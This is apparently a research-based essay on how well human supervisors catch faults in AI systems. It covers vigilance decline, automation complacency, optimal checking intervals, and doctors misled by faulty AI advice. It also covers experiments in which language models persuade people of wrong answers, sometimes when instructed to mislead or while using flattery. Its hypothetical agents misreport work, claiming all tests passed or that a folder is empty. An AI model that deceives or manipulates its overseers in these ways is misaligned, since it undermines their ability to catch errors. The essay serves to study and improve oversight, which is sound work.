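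Demanding more evidence when faults are rare can be sensible. Suppose Ana, the invented supervisor with a d′ of 2.12, wants to make as few mistakes of either kind as possible. If half the items are faulty, her best criterion is a neutral one, which catches 86% of the faults. If 1% are faulty, the same criterion would lead to about 145 mistakes in every 1,000 items, nearly all of them false alarms. She could cut that to about nine by demanding so much evidence that she caught only 13% of the faults. Telling her to be more accurate would therefore encourage her to miss more faults. She needs to know that a missed fault does much more harm than a false alarm, and her employer has to treat her false alarms as the less serious mistake.

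### Remedies that failed

Experimenters have tried several obvious ways to help people miss fewer rare targets, such as slowing them down in case they miss targets because they hurry. Becker and colleagues list the results, which were disappointing.

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they can answer | The effect remained |
| Using an eye tracker to show people which areas they had not searched | They searched no more thoroughly, and the effect was as large as before |
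| Showing half the items at a time | No reduction in the effect |
| Filming people while they searched | Detection improved overall, but rare targets suffered as much as before by comparison |
| Having two people search each display | One study found a reduction and another did not |

The failure of forced delays matters for AI agents because a designer might well add a five-second pause before the "approve" button becomes active. The user can simply wait out the pause without reviewing the action.

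The effect did disappear when the researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. People frequently picked the target when there was one, but they also picked something in every display without one, so an airport that worked this way would have to search every bag. When another team added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect came back. It seems that people can find the most suspicious item even when targets are rare, but then decide that it isn't a target.

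Inserting extra targets with feedback has worked better, and airports already do something similar.

### Whether the effects hold at work

Most of these experiments gave students an unfamiliar task for an hour or two, with nothing at stake. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, complained that researchers had assumed the vigilance decrement more than they had established it. Teichner compared 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal stayed still, like a spot of light, detection fell only slightly, and nearly all of the drop came within about 35 minutes. The drop was larger for moving signals, and Teichner attributed this partly to tired eyes.

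Teichner also criticised researchers for giving participants very little practice, although practice considerably reduces misses, and for usually presenting signals much faster in practice than in the test. Thackray and Touchstone's students in 1985, for instance, practised with about one event a minute and then waited an average of 200 seconds for each one in the test. People who expect frequent signals at first will gradually learn that they are rare and become more reluctant to report one. The National Academies suggest a similar reason for the stricter criterion that many studies find late in a watch. Some of what looks like fatigue may therefore be the low-prevalence effect.

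Experienced professionals do better than students. In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1982), 16 air traffic control instructors, who averaged more than ten years of field experience, watched a simulated radar screen for two hours and reported any altitude outside set limits. Fourteen caught all 40 events, and the other two missed one each. Half of a comparison group of 16 students missed at least one. But the controllers slowed down in the last half-hour about as much as the students did. Thackray and Touchstone worried less about this small delay than about how someone in that state would cope with an emergency. The controllers were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment, and the events were easier to spot than matching altitudes, so the result doesn't prove that controllers at work miss almost nothing.

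Evidence from real jobs is limited. Trained people did get worse during dangerous work on the wartime radar patrols, and quality-control inspectors show a similar decline. Thackray and Touchstone mention Swiss controllers at Zurich airport whose flicker threshold fell gradually over the first six hours of a ten-hour work period and more steeply in the last four. The controllers also reported feeling more tired. These are signs of fatigue, but they don't show whether the controllers missed more conflicts. Hemmerich and colleagues cite reports of attention failures in railway and aviation accidents, but such reports can't establish a decline over time because they leave out all the signals that people caught.

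There are also good reasons to expect a smaller decline at work. Many jobs include conversation, interruptions and a mixture of tasks, and some of these reduce the decline in laboratory experiments. In one experiment that the National Academies describe, people who had practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it took hardly any effort, showed no decline. But such practice may be hard to arrange for supervisors of AI systems, because the systems' faults change with each new model.

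In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), Thackray and Touchstone gave 20 students a computer aid that pointed out possible conflicts but failed to report two, one early in the session and one near the end. Another 20 students had no aid. Everyone caught the early conflict, although those with the aid took twice as long on average. Five of the students with the aid and four of those without it missed the late one. Time on watch therefore seemed to matter more than the aid, but with small groups and only one failure at each end of the session, a moderate effect of the aid could easily have gone undetected. The researchers came to doubt that laboratory work could settle the question, and thought a definite answer might require long field studies, with rare failures introduced into real or highly realistic work.

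The low-prevalence effect is better supported among professionals than the vigilance decrement, since both screeners and radiologists show it. The vigilance decrement is real, but its size in any particular job is uncertain, so an employer who needs to know the size will have to measure it.

### How to build these effects into a test

A company might test the people who review its AI agent by giving them 30 items in 20 minutes, half of them faulty. The reviewers are fresh, and they soon learn that faults are common, so they keep looking and don't need much evidence to flag one. On an ordinary afternoon, the same reviewers might have been working for three hours and not have seen a serious fault since the previous week. They could all get excellent scores on the test, and the company would still learn very little about how they perform on shift.

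A realistic test should last at least as long as people normally work without a break, with faults spread over the whole period. The tester should report results separately for each short interval, because an average over the first half-hour would hide much of the fall in performance. Some faults need to be subtle, because if Thackray and Touchstone had used only the Xs, they would have concluded that students can watch a radar screen for two hours without missing anything.

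Keeping faults rare is harder, because a strong claim about hit rates needs dozens of faults, which at a prevalence of 1% means thousands of items. One compromise is to test comparable groups of reviewers at different fault rates, say 50%, 10% and 2%, and see how quickly the hit rate drops. Testers would still be guessing at the hit rate when one item in a thousand is faulty, but they would at least know that the 50% group's result probably overstates it.

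According to the National Academies, people who train with frequent signals go on to detect more even after signals become rare. This is useful for training, but a practice round full of faults will inflate the test scores that follow. Becker and colleagues avoided this by starting with 40 or 50 practice displays in which targets were as rare as in the test displays.

The test should also present harmless items at the same pace as the real job. When ordinary events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance usually declines more steeply over time, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A reviewer who does well with ten approval prompts an hour may do much worse with a hundred.

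## Over-reliance on a system that is usually right

A supervisor who is rested and alert can still miss a fault because the machine has been right so often that checking it no longer seems worthwhile. Each correct output is a reason to expect another, and each check takes time the supervisor could spend on something else, so people tend to check a system less as it proves itself. Someone who checks less also finds fewer faults, which makes the system seem more reliable than it is and gives them a reason to check even less.

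Past success can have this effect even when no machine is involved. In 2015, a team of British railway workers had a near miss with a train while walking along a line that was still open to trains. They had made the same walk earlier without trouble and assumed they could do it again, according to *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance. The team agreed that complacency was a factor. Accident investigators identified "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of the track-worker incidents they examined from 2005 onwards.

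The label "complacency" may not explain much if it fits three-quarters of incidents. Aerossurance quotes a 2000 objection by Moray and Inagaki that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for missing a signal when the real problem may be poor design. NASA's scheme for classifying aviation incidents defined complacency in terms of an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state", as Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) note in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*. But a reasonable assumption can sometimes be wrong, so to show that an assumption was unjustified, a tester needs to know how much checking would have been enough.

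### How often an ideal operator would check

The psychologist Neville Moray proposed judging operators by how often they check the system rather than by how many failures they miss. The tester works out how often an ideal operator would check, given how often the system fails and how much time and effort each check takes. Real operators count as complacent if they check less often than this, even if nothing goes wrong. Missing a failure that happens between checks doesn't make an operator complacent if the checks were frequent enough.

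Suppose an AI agent copies customer records from one database to another. About once in 60 hours, it starts corrupting records and continues until somebody notices. Each hour of corruption takes two hours to repair, and a check takes one minute. If the supervisor checks every hour, a failure lasts half an hour on average and takes an hour to repair. Spread over the 60 hours, that is one minute of repairs per hour, plus one minute of checking.

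| Time between checks | Checking per hour | Repairs per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 min | 0.25 min | 4.25 min |
| 30 minutes | 2 min | 0.5 min | 2.5 min |
| 1 hour | 1 min | 1 min | 2 min |
| 2 hours | 0.5 min | 2 min | 2.5 min |
| 4 hours | 0.25 min | 4 min | 4.25 min |

An hourly check is the cheapest. In general, if a check takes k hours, the system fails λ times an hour and each unnoticed hour costs D hours of repairs, the best time between checks is:

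T = √(2k / λD)

If the agent became four times as reliable, the best interval between checks would double to two hours. A sensible supervisor should therefore check less often, though cutting back to once a day would be going too far. Still checking every 15 minutes would waste time.

The example also shows why one missed failure is weak evidence about a supervisor. Suppose the agent sometimes loses its connection for 20 minutes, and this does too little harm to justify extra checks. An ideal supervisor who checks every hour will see only a third of these episodes, and so would have a hit rate of 33% if scored on them alone.

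When the work arrives as separate items, the calculation is simpler. A check is worthwhile if the chance of a fault, times the chance that the check finds it, times the time lost if it is missed, exceeds the time the check takes. If a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of faults, and a missed fault wastes ten hours, then checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 1% of items are faulty. After 100 sound items in a row, the fault rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of thumb for runs without a fault, so a reviewer who feels entitled to stop at that point may be stopping too early.

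Moray's standard can be awkward to apply. Someone has to quantify the harm, which is difficult if the harm is a patient's death. The person who does the checking may also not be the one who suffers from a missed fault. In the last example, the reviewer loses five minutes by checking, while the company loses ten hours if a fault gets through. A reviewer with a daily quota might have good reasons of their own to skip checks, and the remedy would be to change the quota. Finally, the ideal rate of checking depends on how often the system fails, which nobody may know for a new AI model. Finding out takes more checking at first than the formula would later require.

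### Steady and varying reliability

The best-known experiment on automation complacency used a simple flight simulation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published it in 1993, and the 1992 report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues appears to describe the same experiment. Twenty-four adults used a joystick to keep a moving symbol on target and also managed the fuel in two tanks, while a computer watched four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on a gauge drifted off centre. Usually the computer showed a red warning light and corrected the problem within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had warned the participants that the computer was not completely reliable.

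For one group, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for some of these people, and 9 of the 16 for the rest. For the other group, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The groups performed about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, people with the varying computer were significantly better at catching the malfunctions it missed, and from the fifth block onwards they caught more than 80% of them. The detection rate of people with the constant computer stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the computer detected nothing. The constant group then improved, but it never caught up.

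The researchers had expected this result because they thought that people form a fixed view of a machine when they first use it, and that nothing in a steady machine's behaviour prompts them to revise it. More surprisingly, it made no significant difference whether the steady computer missed two malfunctions per block or seven. If people had adjusted their checking to the computer's record, those with seven to catch should have done much better. But with 24 participants split among so many conditions, the experiment could have detected only a large difference.

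By Moray's standard, it isn't clear that this was complacency, because the researchers recorded which failures people caught but not how often they looked at the gauges. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a later model of the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, possibly because a fault visible for only ten seconds requires a look at least every ten seconds, no matter how rare it is. When applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with steady, highly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency would have made them less so.

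Parasuraman and colleagues also found that when people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly everything, and the computer's reliability made no difference. The green light was just as misleading in that version, so belief in the light alone does not explain why people missed failures when they had other tasks. They seem to have neglected the gauges because the joystick and the fuel tanks needed their attention. This may explain why Thackray and Touchstone's students, who only had to watch a radar screen, did about as well with a faulty computer aid as without one. It also suggests that if a company's reviewers normally check an agent's output between meetings and messages, the company should not test them when they have no other work.

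Experienced professionals also over-rely on automation. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of a future system in which pilots choose their own routes. A computer aid pointed out conflicts (aircraft on course to come too close together). The aid helped when it worked, but when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice the conflict than when they had no aid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed such studies and concluded that both novices and experts become complacent when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not overcome this.

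### Training with failures

If people rely on a machine because they have never seen it fail, an obvious remedy is to let them see it fail during training. Psychologists in Berlin tested this with a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Participants had to keep the cabin's oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits while doing two smaller tasks. A computer aid raised an alarm when something broke and offered a diagnosis. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tanks, valves and graphs, each of which showed its reading for ten seconds. This design suits Moray's standard well because the researchers could list the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and count how many a person had opened.

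In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 23 engineering students to use a diagnostic aid and warned all of them that it could fail. For about half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults. For the others it worked perfectly. In the later test, the aid gave no alarm for the tenth fault. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail. Those who had seen it fail had also been checking more during quiet periods, at 19 clicks a minute instead of 14.

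When the aid missed another fault later in the test, only 22% of the first group missed it too. They had learned almost as much from a single failure as the others had from the special training. The warning alone had little effect, which is discouraging for employers who rely on a notice that AI can make mistakes.

The training had a narrow effect, however. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students accepted it. Those who had learned not to rely on the aid's silence were as likely to accept it as the others. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues describe, found the reverse. Students who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not keep a closer watch when the aid was silent.

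People apparently trust each function of a system separately. This is sensible, since a fault in one function need not mean a fault in another. Supervisors therefore need training on every kind of failure that matters. A developer who has caught an agent writing bad code may still believe the agent when it reports that all the tests passed.

### Looking without noticing

Students in a study by Bahner and colleagues accepted wrong diagnoses mostly because they had not checked them fully. Of the students who accepted one, 80% had not looked at everything they needed to, and the other 20% accepted it after looking at everything.

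That second group was larger in an experiment reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Fifty-six engineering students worked in the same simulated spacecraft. One group had no aid. The other three had aids that ranged from one that only diagnosed faults to one that also carried out the whole repair once the student agreed. The aids diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then misdiagnosed one. Between 36% and 50% of the students in each aided group followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

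In all, 18 students followed the wrong advice, and 11 of them had first opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. By Moray's standard, these 11 had checked perfectly. But they moved through the readings at their normal pace, while the students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Apparently, the 11 either didn't take in what they saw or dismissed it.

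Logging whether a reviewer opened each file is therefore not enough. A tester could also occasionally ask reviewers what a file contained, or record whether they slow down when a file contradicts the agent's summary.

The same experiment suggests that people check less when checking takes more work. Students opened 98% of the necessary readings when a diagnosis required two readings, but completed 91% of the necessary steps when they also had to adjust the system to be sure. Most of that decline occurred among students with the most automated aid, who tended to look at the readings and skip the adjustments. Making checks quicker may therefore help more than adding another warning.

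Students with an aid still made fewer mistakes overall. Students without one diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly in those three blocks, while students with one scored close to 100% on every fault except the last. Whether the aid is worth using depends on whether the remaining mistakes are worse than the ones it prevented, and on whether it is right as often in real use as it was in the experiment.

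### Doctors with faulty advice

Much of the recent evidence on AI comes from doctors, and studies had found worrying results before modern systems arrived. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's incorrect advice on mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. In another, physicians read heart traces more accurately than they did unaided when the advice was correct, but much less accurately when it was wrong.

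Doctors who understand AI might do better. Qazi and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training about language models, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual sources. Half of the doctors had access to the recommendations as the model wrote them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

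Three physicians who did not know which group a doctor belonged to scored the answers, giving marks for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, while those given faulty advice on three of their six cases averaged 73.3%. The first group also listed the right diagnosis first more often, in 90.5% of cases against 76.1%. These averages probably understate the harm from faulty advice, because they include the three cases where the second group's advice was sound. If both groups did equally well on those, the gap in scores on the other three was about 23 points.

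Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that this shows the effect of wrong information, not of automation. A doctor who reads a persuasive but mistaken note from a colleague, or an out-of-date textbook, may also get the diagnosis wrong, and nobody would call that automation bias. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong and right advice from the same AI, so their comparison can't show whether it mattered that the advice came from a machine. It also mixes the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

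Separating these requires at least two more groups of doctors. One would receive no advice, which would show whether faulty advice is worse than none. The other would receive the same faulty recommendations, word for word, from a source described as an experienced colleague with an equally good record. If this second group made errors as often as the doctors advised by the AI, the problem would be misplaced trust in advice generally. If it made them less often, the difference would be due to automation. The researchers should also record which sources each doctor consulted, in case people check a colleague's advice more carefully than a machine's.

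Other studies answer the first half of the objection. Manzey and colleagues included a group without an aid, and nearly all of its members solved the problem that misled so many of the participants who had one. The older study of heart traces also compared doctors with their own unaided performance. These results show that bad advice can be worse than no advice, at least in those settings. The second half remains open because none of these studies gave people the same advice from a human.

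The objection that people may trust other sources just as readily matters more for choosing a remedy than for measuring the risk. A wrong diagnosis harms the patient just as much if the doctor would also have believed a colleague, and a hospital that wants to know how often its doctors catch an AI's errors can measure that without a comparison to human advice. An AI may also do more damage than a mistaken colleague simply because it gives advice on every case. But if people are equally credulous towards any source, teaching them about the particular weaknesses of AI may not help much.

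### Failing to learn from the results

In Qazi and colleagues' trial, each case was new, and doctors had little chance to discover that the advice was unreliable. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) gave doctors that chance. In its first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, since in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

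The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of those labelled less sensitive. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. Their average ratings were 70 for the first group and 51 for the second. The second rating was about right, but the physicians had left about 13 of the 30 patients in that group untreated, and the drug would have cured about half of those who stayed ill without it.

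In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seven in ten patients recovered whether they received it or not. The physicians again favoured the patients labelled highly sensitive, giving the drug to 78% of them and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the highly sensitive patients and 47 for the others, although the correct rating for both groups was zero.

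Following the labels made it harder to discover that they were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to estimate how many would have recovered without the drug. In the second, those who gave the drug more often also tended to think it worked better. Similarly, a bank that refuses every applicant its AI system rejects will never find out which of them would have repaid a loan, so its staff can't learn from experience whether the system is too strict.

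Neither the physicians' general attitude towards AI nor their rating of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have been a poor substitute for watching what they did.

Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study with members of the public, where they did not present the labels as an AI's. That lends some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, since people seem to have trouble ignoring a label wherever it comes from. The comparison is rough because the two studies differed in their participants as well as in how the labels were described. The task was also very artificial. Real doctors know something about their patients, and they have good reason to follow an established classification rather than reject it after a few dozen cases.

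### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy is to make supervisors reach their own conclusion before they see the machine's, which researchers call a form of cognitive forcing. The hope is that supervisors will then weigh the machine's answer instead of starting from it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think* that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

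A more recent trial found no such benefit. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All the participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in its developers' validation. In the experiment, it was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture shown with each sound also came from a different recording, as a further clue that the system had broken.

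Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others listened, answered and rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the final block, those who had answered first scored 52%, about chance level, while those who had seen the AI's answer first scored 65%. With ten recordings per block and 24 people per group, that gap may be partly luck, but it is no evidence that answering first helped.

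In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and participants would have done better by always following it. In later blocks, they were more accurate than the AI but less accurate than people working alone. The evidence is that some participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and these first answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. These participants then changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell from block to block, even though their accuracy didn't. They seem to have taken each disagreement with the AI as a sign that they were the ones making mistakes.

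That was reasonable given what they had read about the AI. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 96%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree about 22% of recordings, and the AI will be right in 86% of those disagreements, so the doctor is usually right to defer. If the AI's accuracy then drops to 60%, they will disagree about 44% of recordings, and the doctor will be right in 73% of those disagreements. The doctor should now stop deferring, but can't tell from any single disagreement that the odds have changed. As far as the published procedure shows, participants did not learn the right answers as they went along.

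Only 12.5% of participants mentioned a decline in the AI's reliability when asked about the experiment in general, and 37.5% reported one when asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Real systems seldom go from excellent to useless within 40 cases, as this one did, but a slower decline would presumably be even harder to notice. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret.

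Recording people's first answers may still be worthwhile, even if it doesn't improve their final answers. It lets a tester directly measure over-reliance, which is how often people who were right switch to the machine's wrong answer. The tester should also count how often people who were wrong refuse to switch to the machine's right answer, because otherwise a supervisor who never switched would get the best score. When an AI can argue for its answer in conversation, some people will switch because it persuaded them.

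First answers can also expose a failing system. In the example above, the doctor and the AI disagree about two recordings in ten when the AI is working and four in ten when it isn't. One doctor would hardly notice the difference over a morning, but a hospital that pooled several hundred first answers from all its doctors would see the rate of disagreement double. It could then investigate before anyone had worked out whether the doctors or the AI were right.

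## Persuasive and misleading AI output

In most experiments on over-reliance, the machine gave little more than an answer, such as a green light on a gauge or a label of "normal" for a heart sound. People who believed it were relying on its record or reputation. A language model can also argue for its answer and reply to objections, so a supervisor may accept a wrong answer because the argument sounds right. The physicians who followed faulty recommendations from ChatGPT-4o could have done so for either reason.

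The remedy for a supervisor's excessive trust in an AI system depends on why they trust it. A supervisor who puts too much faith in the system's record should become more careful on hearing about its recent failures. That news may do little for a supervisor who finds the system's arguments convincing, and showing them the evidence without the system's commentary might work better.

A supervisor who has wrongly flagged a sound action should change their mind when given a good explanation, so being persuaded isn't in itself a failure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that people can examine, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses their ability to reason. A tester who wants to know how many faults supervisors let through has to count the effects of both, because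 an honest but mistaken argument can also mislead a supervisor.

### A basic test of persuasion

In the simplest test, three comparable groups make the same decisions. The first group gets no advice, the second gets the AI's strongest argument for the right answer, and the third gets its strongest argument for the wrong one. The harm done by persuasion is how much more often the third group decides wrongly than the first. Without the first group, the tester would blame the AI for mistakes that people would have made anyway.

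Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid 888 people to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded them for accuracy. Some worked alone. The rest chatted about each question with either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned a bonus for steering them to an assigned answer. The assigned answer was randomly right or wrong, and the quiz takers knew that their partner might not be helpful.

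| Advice | Wrong answers | Change from no advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | |
| Claude, for the right answer | 17.6% | −12.2 points |
| Paid human, for the right answer | 22.0% | −7.8 points |
| Claude, for the wrong answer | 44.9% | +15.1 points |
| Paid human, for the wrong answer | 37.6% | +7.8 points |

When Claude argued for a wrong answer, people gave that answer about 45% of the time. But people working alone got 30% wrong, so Claude's arguments added about 15 percentage points, roughly twice as many as arguments by paid humans did.

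The group with good advice shows what a supervisor would lose by ignoring the AI altogether. On these figures, Claude's advice would reduce mistakes overall as long as it was right more than about 55% of the time. This assumes that people respond to wrong arguments the same way however often they meet them, which is doubtful. Half of Claude's arguments in the experiment were for wrong answers, and quiz takers became less willing to accept these as the quiz went on. People who had held firmly to a right answer against Claude's argument followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. A supervisor whose AI is nearly always right gets few chances to learn to doubt its arguments, so each wrong one may do more damage.

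Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude was persuasive partly because it sounded certain. It used words such as "completely" more often than the humans did, and people complied more when their persuader used such words. However, DeepSeek v3 used them even more often and was less persuasive than Claude, so certainty can't be the whole explanation.

This design still mixes the effect of an argument with the effect of knowing the AI's answer. A tester can separate them by giving a fourth group the AI's answer with no argument.

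### Track record and argument

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues, reports four experiments on how an adviser's record and arguments combine to influence people. In each experiment, people first answered the questions on their own. They then had four discussions with the adviser, which gave it a good or bad record, and a fifth that measured its influence.

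In the first two experiments, students discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, and the fifth was one they felt unsure about. The first experiment gave them the correct answer after each discussion. In the fifth discussion, students adopted the model's answer 95% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier discussions, 80% if right in two and 61% if right in none. The second experiment gave no feedback, and the model's earlier accuracy made little difference, with figures of 90%, 88% and 89%.

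The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. The fifth question was now the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The model always argued for the wrong answer, so every student who switched made a new mistake. About half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint naming the model's answer. The table shows how many switched.

| | With feedback, model right before | With feedback, model wrong before | No feedback, model right before | No feedback, model wrong before |
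|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

Feedback protected students from a model with a bad record, but it seems to have made a model with a good record more dangerous, since students who knew it had been right four times were easy to talk out of a correct answer. Without feedback, the model that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right, though the gap between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.

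Overall, hints, which gave an answer without an argument, changed 17% of people's answers. Conversations changed 42%, so the arguments had a large effect of their own. Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that conversation increased the influence of a good track record, so the effects of the two may add up.

In their early conversations, students without feedback accepted false claims less often than true ones (48% against 81%). But spotting some false claims didn't make them any warier of the model in the final conversation. They seem to have rejected particular claims from the model without concluding that it was unreliable.

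The fourth experiment recruited American adults online and compared GPT-5 with human advisers. Across all discussions, people ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with humans 65% of the time, counting people who had agreed with the adviser from the start. In the first discussion, when the adviser argued against someone's answer, GPT-5 persuaded them 83% of the time and humans 50%. A good record made only GPT-5 more persuasive. In the final discussion, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time, while the figures for humans were 51% and 45%.

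This doesn't show whether people defer more to a machine than to a person giving the same advice, because the advice differed. The human advisers were other participants, who often knew little about the subject and had to argue for an assigned answer whether or not they believed it. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. An experienced colleague would presumably be more persuasive than these participants.

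Jones and colleagues also had a language model label the tactics used in more than 3,500 conversations. Flattery was the tactic most strongly linked to persuasion. When the model's opening message included flattery, the odds that it would persuade the participant were about two and a half times as high, even after the researchers allowed for how the participant had begun. But the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed receptive. GPT-5 also flattered people much less than GPT-4.5 did and was still very persuasive. A tester could check whether flattery itself persuades people by giving them the same argument with and without the compliments.

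### Recording suspicion

A persuasion test should also record whether people became suspicious. Suppose two reviewers both reject an agent's false claim that a folder is empty. One thinks the agent made a mistake, corrects the error and carries on. The other suspects the agent is trying to mislead people and reports it, which leads someone to examine everything else the agent did that week. Both reviewers have the same hit rate, but the second may have prevented far more harm.

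People find it difficult to tell whether an AI is misleading them by accident or on instruction. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the researchers had instructed the adviser with the worst record to mislead students. The students rated it about equally likely that its false statements were accidental (5.7 out of 7 on average) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). Distrust was also a poor predictor of behaviour, because these students rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 but still adopted its final answer 61% of the time.

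After each decision, a tester might ask whether anything in the AI's case seemed wrong and, if so, whether it looked like a mistake or an attempt to mislead. The tester has to ask this after honest advice as well, since a supervisor who suspects everything is as unhelpful as one who flags everything. The question may make participants suspicious, so some should be asked only at the end.

Suspicion can protect people from manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out an AI's manipulative tactics during a conversation. On a scale of 0 to 100, people who used it moved 3.3 points towards the view the AI was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. Because the AI tried to manipulate both groups, the comparison can't show whether such warnings would also make people less willing to accept honest advice.

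### From students to trained staff

The 48% from Jones and colleagues' third experiment is not a reliable forecast for professional reviewers. The students averaged about 21 years old and had no financial reward for being right. They answered only about half of the original questions correctly, no better than guessing between two options. Each discussion lasted at most five minutes, and the students weren't allowed to look anything up. They had also consented to some deception, which staff may not have done.

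A developer who knows a program well and can run the code is in a much stronger position. But the developer may have dozens of other changes to review, and the agent has usually examined the code more recently. We can't tell from puzzle questions which of these differences matters more.

Students who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a subject resisted persuasion no better than others, but very few claimed advanced knowledge, so the results do not show that expertise is useless. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking did resist somewhat better.

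The finding about feedback seems more likely to carry over. A reviewer who approves a change with a hidden defect may not find out for months, if ever. That is close to the condition where students failed to learn that their adviser was always wrong.

Testing a group of supervisors on their own work would be the best way to find out how persuadable they are. Akbulut and colleagues provide evidence for this. They had 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India discuss public policy, finance or health with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and the results varied by subject and country. How often the model used manipulative tactics also didn't consistently predict whether it changed people's minds, so counting such tactics in an agent's messages can't replace testing people.

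Their comparison group is also worth copying. These participants read cards that favoured one side, as the model did, rather than getting no information. This helps to separate the effect of a conversation from the effect of one-sided information.

### When checking increases confidence in a wrong answer

Explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad, even though they give a supervisor more to check. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to an AI's advice led people to follow correct advice more often (74.6% of the time instead of 69.9%), but they rejected wrong advice about as often as before (37.7% instead of 40.0%). If we count rejecting correct advice as a false alarm, d′ rose only from about 0.27 to 0.35. Greater acceptance is still a gain if the AI is usually right.

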